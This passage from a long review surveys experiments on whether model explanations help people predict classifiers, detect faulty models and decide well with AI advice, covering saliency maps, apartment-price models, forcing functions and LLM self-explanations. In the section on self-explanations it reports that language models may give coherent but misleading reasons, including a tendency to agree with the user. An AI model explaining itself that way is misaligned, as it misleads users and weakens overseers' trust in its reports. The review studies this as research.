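People who saw 225 of BERT's outputs without explanations didn't learn to predict it either. They did about as well as someone who knew nothing about the classifier. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment, 50 examples made a large difference. The results probably differ because the photograph model followed obvious patterns, such as usually answering "no" when asked if it was raining, while BERT's outputs depended on subtle differences in wording.

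### Where to look and what to look for

The largest gains from explanations came in an experiment with images. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and tested six kinds of saliency map on three tasks:

- telling wolves from huskies, with a model that had learned to judge by the background, such as snow or grass;
- telling apart the leaves of two plant families with similar shapes;
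- telling kit foxes from red foxes, which the model often confused.

Each person did one task with one type of explanation, or none. In each of three rounds, they studied five images with the model's answers and then predicted its answers to seven new images shown without explanations. They could look back at the practice images, so they didn't have to rely on memory. For the wolves and foxes, the model was wrong about half of the images, so recognizing the animal didn't by itself help people predict the model's answer.

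The table shows average accuracy over the three rounds, calculated from the published scores. It includes three of the six methods and a control map that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image without using the model.

| | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Control map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Basic saliency map | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
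| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 points on wolves and huskies. On leaves, the basic map and SmoothGrad each added about 10 points. No method helped with foxes. The control map did no better than having no explanation on two tasks and only slightly better on leaves, so the large gains probably didn't come from people paying more attention when they saw a map.

Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on foxes because a map highlights a region without showing what about it matters. If a map highlights snow behind a wolf, the viewer can guess the rule immediately. If it highlights a fox's ear, the viewer doesn't know whether the model is responding to the ear's length, shape or colour. To test this, the researchers used software to measure how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The regions were very similar for foxes, and across all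 the results, the maps tended to help less when the regions were more similar. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just three tasks and they differed in other ways too.

They also checked whether the maps that described the model most accurately were the most useful. The standard test of accuracy removes the highlighted pixels and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Scores on this test didn't predict how much a map helped people, and some of the highest-scoring methods were among the least useful. Baer and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment by Kares and colleagues, who compared three kinds of saliency map. Which kind was best depended on whether the maps were judged by users' ratings, tests of users' understanding or automatic measures.

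### Spotting a faulty model

Explanations might show that something is wrong with a model even if they don't help people predict every answer. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to imagine working in quality control for a company that sells models that recognise animals. The participants looked at photographs of dogs with a model's answers and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

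| | Basic saliency map | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model that relied on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

*(median ratings)*

People firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see its answers were wrong. The maps were unlikely to help much with this fault, because in a separate check, maps for wrongly labelled images looked much like those from a model that had learned the correct labels.

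For the model that relied on backgrounds, most people said the map didn't highlight what they expected. Two of its three median ratings were lower than the sound model's, so the maps may have made people somewhat suspicious. Some people still recommended the model. Since every participant saw maps, the study can't show how people would have judged the models without them.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a group that saw only the model's answers. They also told half of their 200 participants what kinds of fault to look for. Each faulty model relied on one of three irrelevant signals that the researchers had added to the training images: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

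People who didn't know what to look for couldn't reliably detect the faults with any type of explanation. Among those who did know, only one method, TCAV, helped, and only with visible signals. TCAV measures how much a model relies on a concept the user has chosen, such as stripes, so it can help only if the user already suspects that concept.

A saliency map has a similar limitation. If a model for reading X-rays relies on a hospital's tag, the map can highlight the tag only on an X-ray that has one, so someone who checks untagged X-rays will see nothing unusual. The researchers compared faulty and sound models' maps of untagged X-rays and couldn't reliably tell them apart. Maps could also highlight a tag that the model didn't use.

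A user who suspects that a model relies on the tag can test this more directly by adding the tag to some untagged X-rays and seeing whether the model's answers change. The researchers used this test to confirm which models were faulty. They counted a model as relying on a signal if adding it switched the answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time.

### Why the results differ

Differences in starting scores don't explain the pattern, although someone who can already predict most of a model's answers has little to gain. Hase and Bansal's students started at 63% on text and 71% on tables, yet LIME clearly helped only on tables. Colin and colleagues' participants started at about 60% on both the wolf and fox tasks, but only those given the wolf task improved.

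The type of data probably matters more. Every record in a table has the same features, so what someone learns about how the model uses education in one person's record may help with the next. Two film reviews may share few important words, and an explanation of "bittersweet" is little use for a review that doesn't contain it. In images, some features recur, such as the snow behind many wolves, but others, such as the relevant detail of a fox's ear, may be hard to describe.

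This suggests that an explanation helps when people can turn it into a short rule that applies to new cases. "Snow means wolf" is such a rule, and the list of influential words gave people several. However, none of these experiments varied only whether the explanation provided such a rule, and they differed from one another in many other respects.

Finding the rule can be hard even when the explanation is accurate. In the 2026 experiment by Baer and colleagues, participants had to notice what the shaded parts of the lines had in common. As a group, those with fully accurate shading predicted better than chance by the seventh practice line, while the other groups never clearly did so in 20 lines. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 participants described only the shading and nothing about the line beneath it. These 23 may have had trouble with the format of the explanation rather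 than its accuracy.

### When explanations disagree

People who use these methods also have to decide which explanation to believe. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement between explanations and used the answers to design measures of it. Some of these measures compare two explanations by their top features, the order of those features, and whether each feature raises or lowers the output.

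For example, suppose two methods explain why a model refused a loan. One ranks debts as the most important feature, followed by income and late payments. The other ranks income first, followed by debts and age. They share two of their top three features, but neither has the same rank in both.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. They also asked data scientists how they would resolve such disagreements, and many relied on improvised rules of thumb.

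Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. A basic saliency map measures the effect of a tiny change to the input, while SHAP measures the effect of adding or removing a feature, and these can differ for the same model. But a user who doesn't know this might choose whichever explanation best matches what they already believe. They would then learn little about the model and could miss the kind of fault they hoped the explanation would reveal.

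### Asking the model questions

Another approach lets users ask for the information they need. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2023) built TalkToModel, a system that answers typed questions about a model. A user can ask why the model made a prediction, or what it would predict if one of the patient's details were different. A language model translates the question into a command, and the system runs it on the model being explained and reports the result.

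In tests with a model that predicts disease, 73% of healthcare workers agreed they would rather use TalkToModel than a point-and-click dashboard. Among machine-learning professionals, 85% agreed TalkToModel was easier to use for getting explanations. These figures measure opinions of the tool, so they don't show that people became better at predicting the model by themselves.

A user who can ask what the model would do with a particular patient doesn't need to predict the output, because the system can run the model and report it. This avoids the problem of applying an old explanation to a new case. But the user still has to think of the right question, and the people who didn't know about the tags and stripes would have had no reason to ask about them.

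## Whether understanding a model helps people decide with it

Someone who can predict a model's output still has to decide whether to act on it, which requires noticing when the model is wrong. To test whether understanding helps, researchers give people a task and a model's advice, show some of them how the model reached that advice, and count how many final decisions are right. The advice usually helps, but seeing how the model reached it has mostly added little, and in some experiments it made people worse at catching the model's mistakes.

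### Complementarity and overreliance

A person and a model show *complementarity* when they do better together than either does alone. *Overreliance* means following the model's advice when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting advice that is right.

Suppose a person would get 70 of 100 yes/no questions right alone, and a model gets 80 right. Their errors might fall like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
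|---|---|---|
| Person right | 58 | 12 |
| Person wrong | 22 | 8 |

They disagree on 34 questions. If the person sees the model's answers and then makes the final decisions, the result is

final score = 80 + model errors corrected − correct answers overruled

| What the person does when they disagree | Errors corrected | Correct answers overruled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the model's answer | 0 | 0 | 80 |
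| Always keeps her own answer | 12 | 22 | 70 |
| Tosses a coin | 6 | 11 | 75 |
| Keeps her own answer mostly where the model errs | 9 | 4 | 85 |
| Always picks the right answer | 12 | 0 | 92 |

She does better than the model only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. Trusting her own judgement isn't enough, because the model is right in 22 of the 34 disagreements. She needs some sign of which disagreements the model is wrong about, and researchers hoped that explanations would provide one.

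In the fourth row she still accepts 11 of the model's 20 errors, an overreliance rate of 55%. A pair can therefore show complementarity while missing most of the model's mistakes. If the person's own 30 errors included all 20 of the model's, she could not beat the model's score of 80 by choosing between the two answers, because she would never have the correct answer when the model was wrong.

Complementarity seems to be uncommon. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a systematic review and meta-analysis, calls it "synergy" and distinguishes it from "augmentation", in which the pair only has to beat the person alone. It found no synergy on average, with combinations doing worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This average can hide successes, and it depends on how much people and AI differed in accuracy in the studies. Where the AI is much more accurate,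 almost any human change to its answers will lower the pair's accuracy.

### The apartment-price experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the most thorough test of a readable model as a decision aid. The team registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants used a linear model to help them estimate the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

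The simpler version of the model used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version added bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. For each version, one group saw the model's workings and another saw only which features it used and what it predicted. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two versions gave the same price after rounding, with one exception described below. Differences between the four groups with a model therefore came from how it was presented rather than from what it predicted.

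In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the true price each time. For each of twelve more apartments, those with a model then

1. guessed what the model would predict;
2. saw its prediction;
3. gave their own estimate of the selling price.

People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than everyone else, including people who saw no formula.

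Being better at predicting the model's output did not help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people were less accurate than the model, so they would have done better by copying it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people given the visible two-feature model to follow its predictions more closely than people given the hidden eight-feature model, but found no significant difference. The experiment was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference.

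That comparison changes two things at once, so opposite effects could cancel out. The appendix reports tests of visibility alone, across all four groups. Visibility mattered in the first and third experiments, but apparently in opposite directions. People who saw the model's workings followed it a little less closely on ordinary apartments in the first experiment and a little more closely in the third. The results therefore give no reason to expect a consistent effect.

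The last two apartments in the test had too many bathrooms. One was an invented one-bedroom apartment of 726 square feet with three bathrooms, which the two-feature formula prices at $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the price would be $816,000. Anyone who saw the formula could work out that the model was adding $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. Yet people who saw how the model worked stayed closer to its inflated price than people who didn't.

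The other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. This was the exception, since the eight-feature version predicted about $1,100,000. People without a model came closest to the true price. Among people with a model, those who saw its workings did worse than those who didn't.

### Why visible workings did not help

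The other three experiments changed the set-up to find out why.

| Experiment | People | What was new | Catching large mistakes with visible workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, close to typical US prices | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw a model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about odd apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

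The second experiment ruled out the possibility that New York's prices had simply confused people. The third used *weight of advice*, a measure of how far someone moves towards advice after receiving it:

weight of advice = change from first to final estimate / distance from first estimate to the model's prediction

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward a model's prediction. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one, and it did not depend on whether the hidden model's predictions were labelled "model" or "human expert". This time, though, people who could see the model's workings corrected its large mistakes as well as the others did.

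Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload and *anchoring*, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number the person has already seen. The coefficients on screen may distract people from the apartment itself, so that they don't notice the third bathroom. In the first two experiments, people could also see their own guess of the model's prediction while they estimated the price. Those who knew the formula guessed that the prediction would be high and anchored on that guess. Those who couldn't see the formula tended to assume that the model would account for the odd layout, so they anchored on a lower, more sensible guess. In the third experiment, everyone anchored on an estimate they had made before seeing any model.

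The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model and removed that anchor by no longer asking people to guess the model's prediction. Without a warning, people who could see the model's workings again did worse than those who couldn't on two one-bedroom apartments with three bathrooms. When a red message pointed out the unusual combination, both groups did better. The gap between them disappeared for one apartment, and for the other it was in the same direction but no longer significant (p = 0.10).

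This supports the idea that people overlooked the bathrooms, but it doesn't establish that too much information was the reason. The two-feature formula has only three numbers. If numbers distract people, the eight-feature version should have been clearly worse for catching mistakes, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw no strong effect of the number of features. A price may also look more justified when people can see how it adds up. The warning could have weakened that impression too, since people were asked to take the unusual layout into account. The experiments can't separate the two explanations.

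### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Most work on decisions has used black boxes with local explanations, rather than models that people can read directly, such as a linear model of apartment prices. Many early studies reported that the explanations improved people's accuracy. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that the AI alone was more accurate than the people it was helping in the earlier studies they compared. For example, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 51% right alone and 75% with an AI, but the AI alone got 87%. An explanation that only led people to copy the AI would therefore have improved their accuracy and seemed successful.

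They therefore set up tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Altogether, 1,626 people took part, and about 100 completed the task in each group. Those who judged reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, a score they couldn't reach by copying the AI.

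One group worked alone. A second saw the AI's answer and a percentage for how confident it was. Other groups also saw explanations, which took several forms:

- highlighted words that supported the AI's answer;
- highlighted words for both possible answers;
- an "adaptive" version that showed the case for the other answer only when the AI's confidence was low.

For some groups a person chose the highlights instead of LIME. The LSAT explanations were short written arguments based on a test-preparation book.

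Every group with AI help did better than both unaided people and the AI alone, so complementarity is possible. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlights for the AI's answer were added. No explanation significantly improved accuracy on any task compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence, and highlights chosen by a person did no better than LIME's.

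The confidence score was hard to beat because it indicated which of the AI's answers were more likely to be wrong. The AI made 8 errors on the 50 beer reviews, and 7 of them were among the 25 reviews where its confidence was lower. A simple rule would have been to accept the AI's answers to the other 25 and judge these 25 without help. With the usual 82% accuracy on those, a person following this rule would have scored about 89% overall, the same as the confidence group's average. The lower-confidence reviews may also have been harder for people, so the match could be partly luck.

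When the AI was right, explanations that highlighted support for its answer made people more likely to answer correctly. When it was wrong on beer reviews or LSAT questions, explanations of its answer made people more likely to answer incorrectly, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, explanations raised people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these errors were obvious to most people, who then learned to be wary of the AI. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested a type of model that bases its answer on concepts that people have names for, and the effect of its support on people's accuracy also depended on whether the model was right.

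Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. Of the 138 people who mentioned using the explanations in a sample of written comments, 17 said they used them to judge the AI's reasoning, and 29 said they used the highlights to read faster.

### Making people think first

If people don't examine explanations, a designer can try to make them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed the *cognitive forcing function* from medicine, where a checklist or a compulsory pause interrupts a doctor's first impression. In the three versions they tried, people had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's answer, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

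The 199 people in the analysis had to look at a photograph of a meal, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options, and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time and listed its four best replacements, with the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour for each. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient.

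| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation, after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals: correct | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong: correct | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got wrong: followed the AI | | 64% | 48% |

Working alone, people could find the right ingredient in about half of the meals where the AI was wrong. When they saw the AI's wrong suggestion with an explanation and no forcing step, they found the right ingredient in one in twelve. The forcing steps cut overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people would still have done better on these meals without the AI.

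Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the scored meals, so the averages imply that people who went through a forcing step were about 5 points less accurate on the meals it got right. They had become more sceptical, but not much better at telling good advice from bad. Both groups scored well below the 75% they would have got by copying the AI's choice of ingredient.

People also rated the versions with forcing steps as more complex, and people who trusted or liked a version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues compared people by how much they said they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, only those who said they enjoy it improved significantly on the complete task of picking both the ingredient and the best replacement, and their accuracy rose only from 2% to 11%. For picking the ingredient, the improvement was about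 the same for everyone.

In the third apartment experiment, asking people to estimate the price before they saw the model's estimate also removed the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings. Their early estimate gave them something to compare with the model's. This can work only if they know enough to make a reasonable estimate.

### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) think people accept bad advice because they weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from getting it right, and often decide, perhaps without noticing, that checking isn't worth it. They doubt that a fixed mental weakness is the cause.

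Suppose a correct answer pays 10 cents and each second of effort feels like losing 0.1 cents. Suppose also that the AI is right 80% of the time, and that solving the task alone or checking the AI's explanation always leads to the right answer. Copying the AI is then worth 8 cents on average.

| | Copy the AI | Solve it alone | Check the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task: 10 seconds to solve, 10 to check | 8.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
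| Hard task: 50 seconds to solve, 45 to check | 8.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Hard task: 50 seconds to solve, 10 to check | 8.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Second row again, but a correct answer pays 40 cents | 32.0 | 35.0 | 35.5 |

In the first row, people do the work with or without an explanation, so the explanation changes nothing. In the second, reading the explanation takes nearly as long as doing the task, so people copy the model's answer. The explanation reduces overreliance only in the third row. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that earlier experiments missed this effect because they used tasks where checking an answer took about as much effort as solving the problem. For example, reading an argument about an LSAT passage is about as much work as reading the passage, and the same is true of adding up the calories of listed ingredients and judging the meal.

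They tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. With easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance, as in earlier work. With harder mazes, people who saw explanations relied less on wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced overreliance more. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer paid more. In the last experiment, people valued an explanation more, in money, when the maze was harder or the explanation was simpler.

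So overreliance isn't inevitable, and how participants are paid can change it. This matters when interpreting studies that pay a flat fee, as many on Mechanical Turk do. Doctors have more at stake in each decision than these participants do, but they also have less time.

By the same reasoning, if the AI in the table were right 98% of the time, copying its answer would be worth 9.8 cents, more than the 9 cents from a ten-second check. People who weigh these payoffs sensibly would then stop checking and accept nearly all of the remaining errors. That is fine for a 10-cent question, but less so when the rare error is a missed cancer, unless the person deciding gives that harm its full weight.

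### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Explanations from language models are fluent and quick to read, which could make them either easier to check or more persuasive. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with university students, who earned money for each correct answer on two kinds of problem.

In the first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a three-by-three grid of shapes. They answered each puzzle on their own, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer, but the explanation didn't improve it further (49%), even though the students had all thought about the puzzle first. Their confidence barely changed after the AI's answer but rose after the explanation.

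Two larger studies, one using visual puzzles and the other LSAT questions, compared separate groups of 20 students. For each study, the researchers picked ten hard problems, six of which the AI got right. Some groups saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw a written explanation from a language model or the probability the AI gave to each option. In the LSAT study, one group saw explanations by experts.

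| | Accepted the AI's correct answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy (AI alone: 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, language-model explanation | 84% | 16% | 57% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| LSAT, AI's answer alone | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| LSAT, language-model explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |
| LSAT, expert explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |

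The first version of the paper concluded from the puzzles that language-model explanations make people much less able to recover from the AI's errors. The revised version, which has a new title, withdraws this conclusion. It reports that the differences in recovery between types of support were not statistically significant, and that nothing added to the AI's answer significantly improved accuracy on the puzzles. The 16% and 38% come from only 80 answers each, so chance could explain much of the gap.

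On the LSAT questions, people who saw language-model explanations accepted more of the AI's correct answers and corrected more of its errors than people who saw only its answers. Persuasion alone should have made them accept more of its wrong answers too. Two thirds of their 24-point lead came from accepting correct answers, and one third from correcting wrong ones.

The result on correcting errors calls for caution because the gap between 28% and 48% is about as large as the gap on the puzzles, which was not significant with groups of the same size. The paper also reports the same test statistic for LSAT recovery and LSAT accuracy, so one of them may be a copying mistake. No group answered the LSAT questions without an AI, so the 73% score can't demonstrate complementarity, even though it is higher than the AI's.

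Probabilities worked poorly on the LSAT questions because the language model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the AI's confidence was low for most of its errors, partly because the researchers had adjusted the scores to match its real error rate. A confidence score is a useful guide only if it drops when the AI is likely to be wrong, and the system's builders need to check that it does.

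Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a problem posed in words, but that a reader has to translate it back into shapes to use it on a visual puzzle. They add that the two tasks also differed in their models, explanations and probabilities, so the studies can't show which of these differences mattered.

### Persuading people or saving them effort

Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations tend to convince people whether or not the AI is right, and call for explanations that inform people instead. This fits the study of misleading rules described earlier, in which law students approved of a model after reading a summary that hid its use of race. Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that an explanation can reduce overreliance if checking the answer with it takes less effort than the alternatives.

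The two positions overlap more than they conflict. When checking takes a lot of effort, people may well take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. The positions lead to different predictions when an explanation is easy to follow but the answer is wrong. People should accept the answer anyway if explanations mainly persuade, but catch the mistake if effort is the obstacle.

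People missed the two-feature apartment model's mistake even though its workings are only two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction. The formula makes only the arithmetic easy to check, and the arithmetic was correct. To spot the mistake, the reader has to know what a third bathroom is worth in a one-bedroom apartment, and to think of it at the right moment. By contrast, anyone can check an AI's proposed route through a maze by tracing it, without knowing anything about the AI. An argument about an LSAT passage is somewhere in between, since the reader can compare each step with the text.

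An easy-to-follow account of a model therefore doesn't necessarily help people check its answers. This would explain why people with the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model but no better at deciding with it. It would also explain why explanations helped with mazes but not with beer reviews, where highlighted words show what influenced the AI and readers still have to judge the review themselves. This is only a plausible interpretation, because the tasks were very different and none of the experiments varied ease of following and usefulness for checking independently.

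Understanding a model may be more useful before anyone relies on it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design their odd apartments because they had read the model's coefficients and seen that it would overvalue bathrooms. Caruana and colleagues similarly found their pneumonia model's problem with chest pain by studying its graphs. In both cases, experts had time to look for faults in the model as a whole, whereas the participants in the apartment study had to estimate the price of one apartment at a time.

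For people in that position, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, collecting the user's own estimate first, and warning the user when a case is unusual. The warning worked in their fourth experiment, but the researchers had written it for apartments they knew the model would overprice. In ordinary use, a second program would have to pick out the unusual cases, and people would have to keep taking its warnings seriously after some false alarms.

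## Predicting a language model from its own explanations

Users can ask a large language model why it gave an answer, and it will write a reason. Such a *self-explanation* needs no separate method like LIME and usually reads well. But the model writes it as it writes any other text, so it may not describe how it reached the answer. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that models may give coherent but misleading reasons because of bias, invented facts or a tendency to agree with the user.

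Researchers can check some self-explanations by running the model again. For example, if an explanation includes a specific edit to the text that should reverse the model's answer, they can make the edit and see whether the answer changes. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) reports that the results of such checks depended heavily on the model and the dataset, and that free-form reasons can't be checked this way. A single failed check isn't conclusive, because the same model can give different answers and reasons on different runs.

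Users may care more about what a model will do next than about how it reached an answer. A rule in a decision set specifies which cases it covers, but a language model's explanation of its answer to one question doesn't. The reader has to infer how the model would answer other questions, and researchers can test whether those inferences are right.

### From one question to the next

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" about penguins too. If it answers "no", it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the reader about the model. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) built a test of counterfactual simulation on this idea:

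1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write several follow-up questions that the explanation ought to settle.
3. People decide what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each follow-up. They may use common sense to fill gaps, but have to stick to the explanation where it applies.
4. The researchers drop the follow-ups that the explanation doesn't settle, put the rest to the model, and compare its answers with the implied ones.

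They then calculate two scores:

precision = share of the remaining follow-ups on which the model gives the implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of remaining follow-ups

Suppose the explanation about birds leaves three follow-ups, "Can penguins fly?", "Can ostriches fly?" and "Can sparrows fly?", and the model answers "yes" only for sparrows. Precision is then 1/3. One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in the pair, ignoring common words such as "can". Each pair here shares one word out of three, so similarity is 1/3 and generality is 2/3. An explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question can be precise but not very useful.

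Chen and colleagues used yes/no questions that require several facts to answer. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. It did not clearly depend on whether the model reasoned step by step before answering or justified its answer afterwards. In one failure, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in a Muslim-majority country don't commonly eat pork. But it answered "no" when the researchers asked whether pork belly was hard to find there.

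People also rated how factual and logical the explanations were. These ratings barely correlated with precision (0.01), although raters agreed with one another somewhat (0.39). Chen and colleagues therefore doubt that training models to write explanations people approve of will make the models easier to predict.

Precision doesn't measure simulation gain, because nobody made predictions without the explanations. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, and average precision was about 80%. If the follow-ups were about as hard as the originals, someone who knew the right answers could have ignored the explanations and done nearly as well. Knowing the right answers can't account for the results on another task, choosing the better of two replies to a post, because the models were right only 67% of the time but precision averaged 89%. However, GPT-4 replaced the human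 readers on that task, and it might have predicted some of the choices, especially its own, without any explanation.

### Summaries and medical advice

Most of what language models write isn't a yes/no answer, and nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore asked only whether the expected content appears. They had GPT-4 Turbo summarise news articles and give medical suggestions, and split each explanation into separate points. If a model explains that a summary should include the key event, a quotation and the outcome, a new article counts as a test only if it contains all three. If the new summary leaves out only the quotation, precision, the share of expected points that appear, is 2/3.

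| | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.81–0.89 | 0.49–0.52 |
| Medical suggestions | 0.51–0.59 | 0.20–0.26 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skills better than they explain the use of knowledge. A small detail can change medical advice completely. In their example, a model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up more thoroughly, but to stop taking a caffeine supplement if they mention one.

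The gap may also come from the method. GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones, and three students marked each task. The researchers had told the model to keep its explanations of summaries abstract. Almost anyone would expect a news summary to include the key event, so readers might have predicted much of the content without an explanation. This test didn't measure how well readers predicted without explanations either.

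### People with and without the explanation

Hong and Roth made that comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026). They asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. In the first phase, participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

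The researchers used 50 starting questions, each with seven follow-ups. Language models wrote three of the follow-ups freely, and the other four followed predefined types of change. One type changed the conditions so that the right answer should reverse. For example, GPT-4 had answered that you can't replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. The follow-up asked whether you could if someone altered the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. GPT-4's explanation had mentioned shape and weight, but also that Oscars are awards and that the game would damage them, so a reader can't tell which reason would decide the new answer.

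| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant fact added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Strength of a word changed ("all" to "some") | 82% | 84% |
| Conditions changed to reverse the answer | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
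| Overall, as published | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Each phase had 700 predictions, 100 for each kind of follow-up. The rows imply that 430 predictions were correct without explanations and 445 with them, which would make the overall figure with explanations 63.6%.

Chance could easily produce a gain of 15 correct predictions if the two sets of 700 are independent. The standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. But the same people apparently answered the same questions twice, and pairing each answer with the earlier one can reveal smaller effects. With paired answers, the gain would be significant only if at most 57 of the 700 predictions had changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Hong and Roth don't report how many changed. Each person also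 made many predictions, which increases the uncertainty. No group went through both phases without explanations, which would have shown the effect of practice.

Hong and Roth nevertheless state in their abstract that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people as well as for language models. People's accuracy rose for five kinds of follow-up, stayed the same for one and fell for another. Hong and Roth report no significance test and acknowledge that the study had limited power to detect small effects. The results are compatible with a modest benefit or none. People's confidence in their predictions rose by more than a point on a five-point scale, although their accuracy hardly improved.

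Participants' written comments suggest why explanations helped only sometimes. Explanations helped when they contained a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. One person read that school lunch programmes serve only eligible students and inferred that GPT-4 would say lunch was not guaranteed. Other follow-ups were so close to the original question that people could already predict the answer. When a follow-up changed the conditions, the explanation often didn't address the change. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

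### Why language models seemed to gain more

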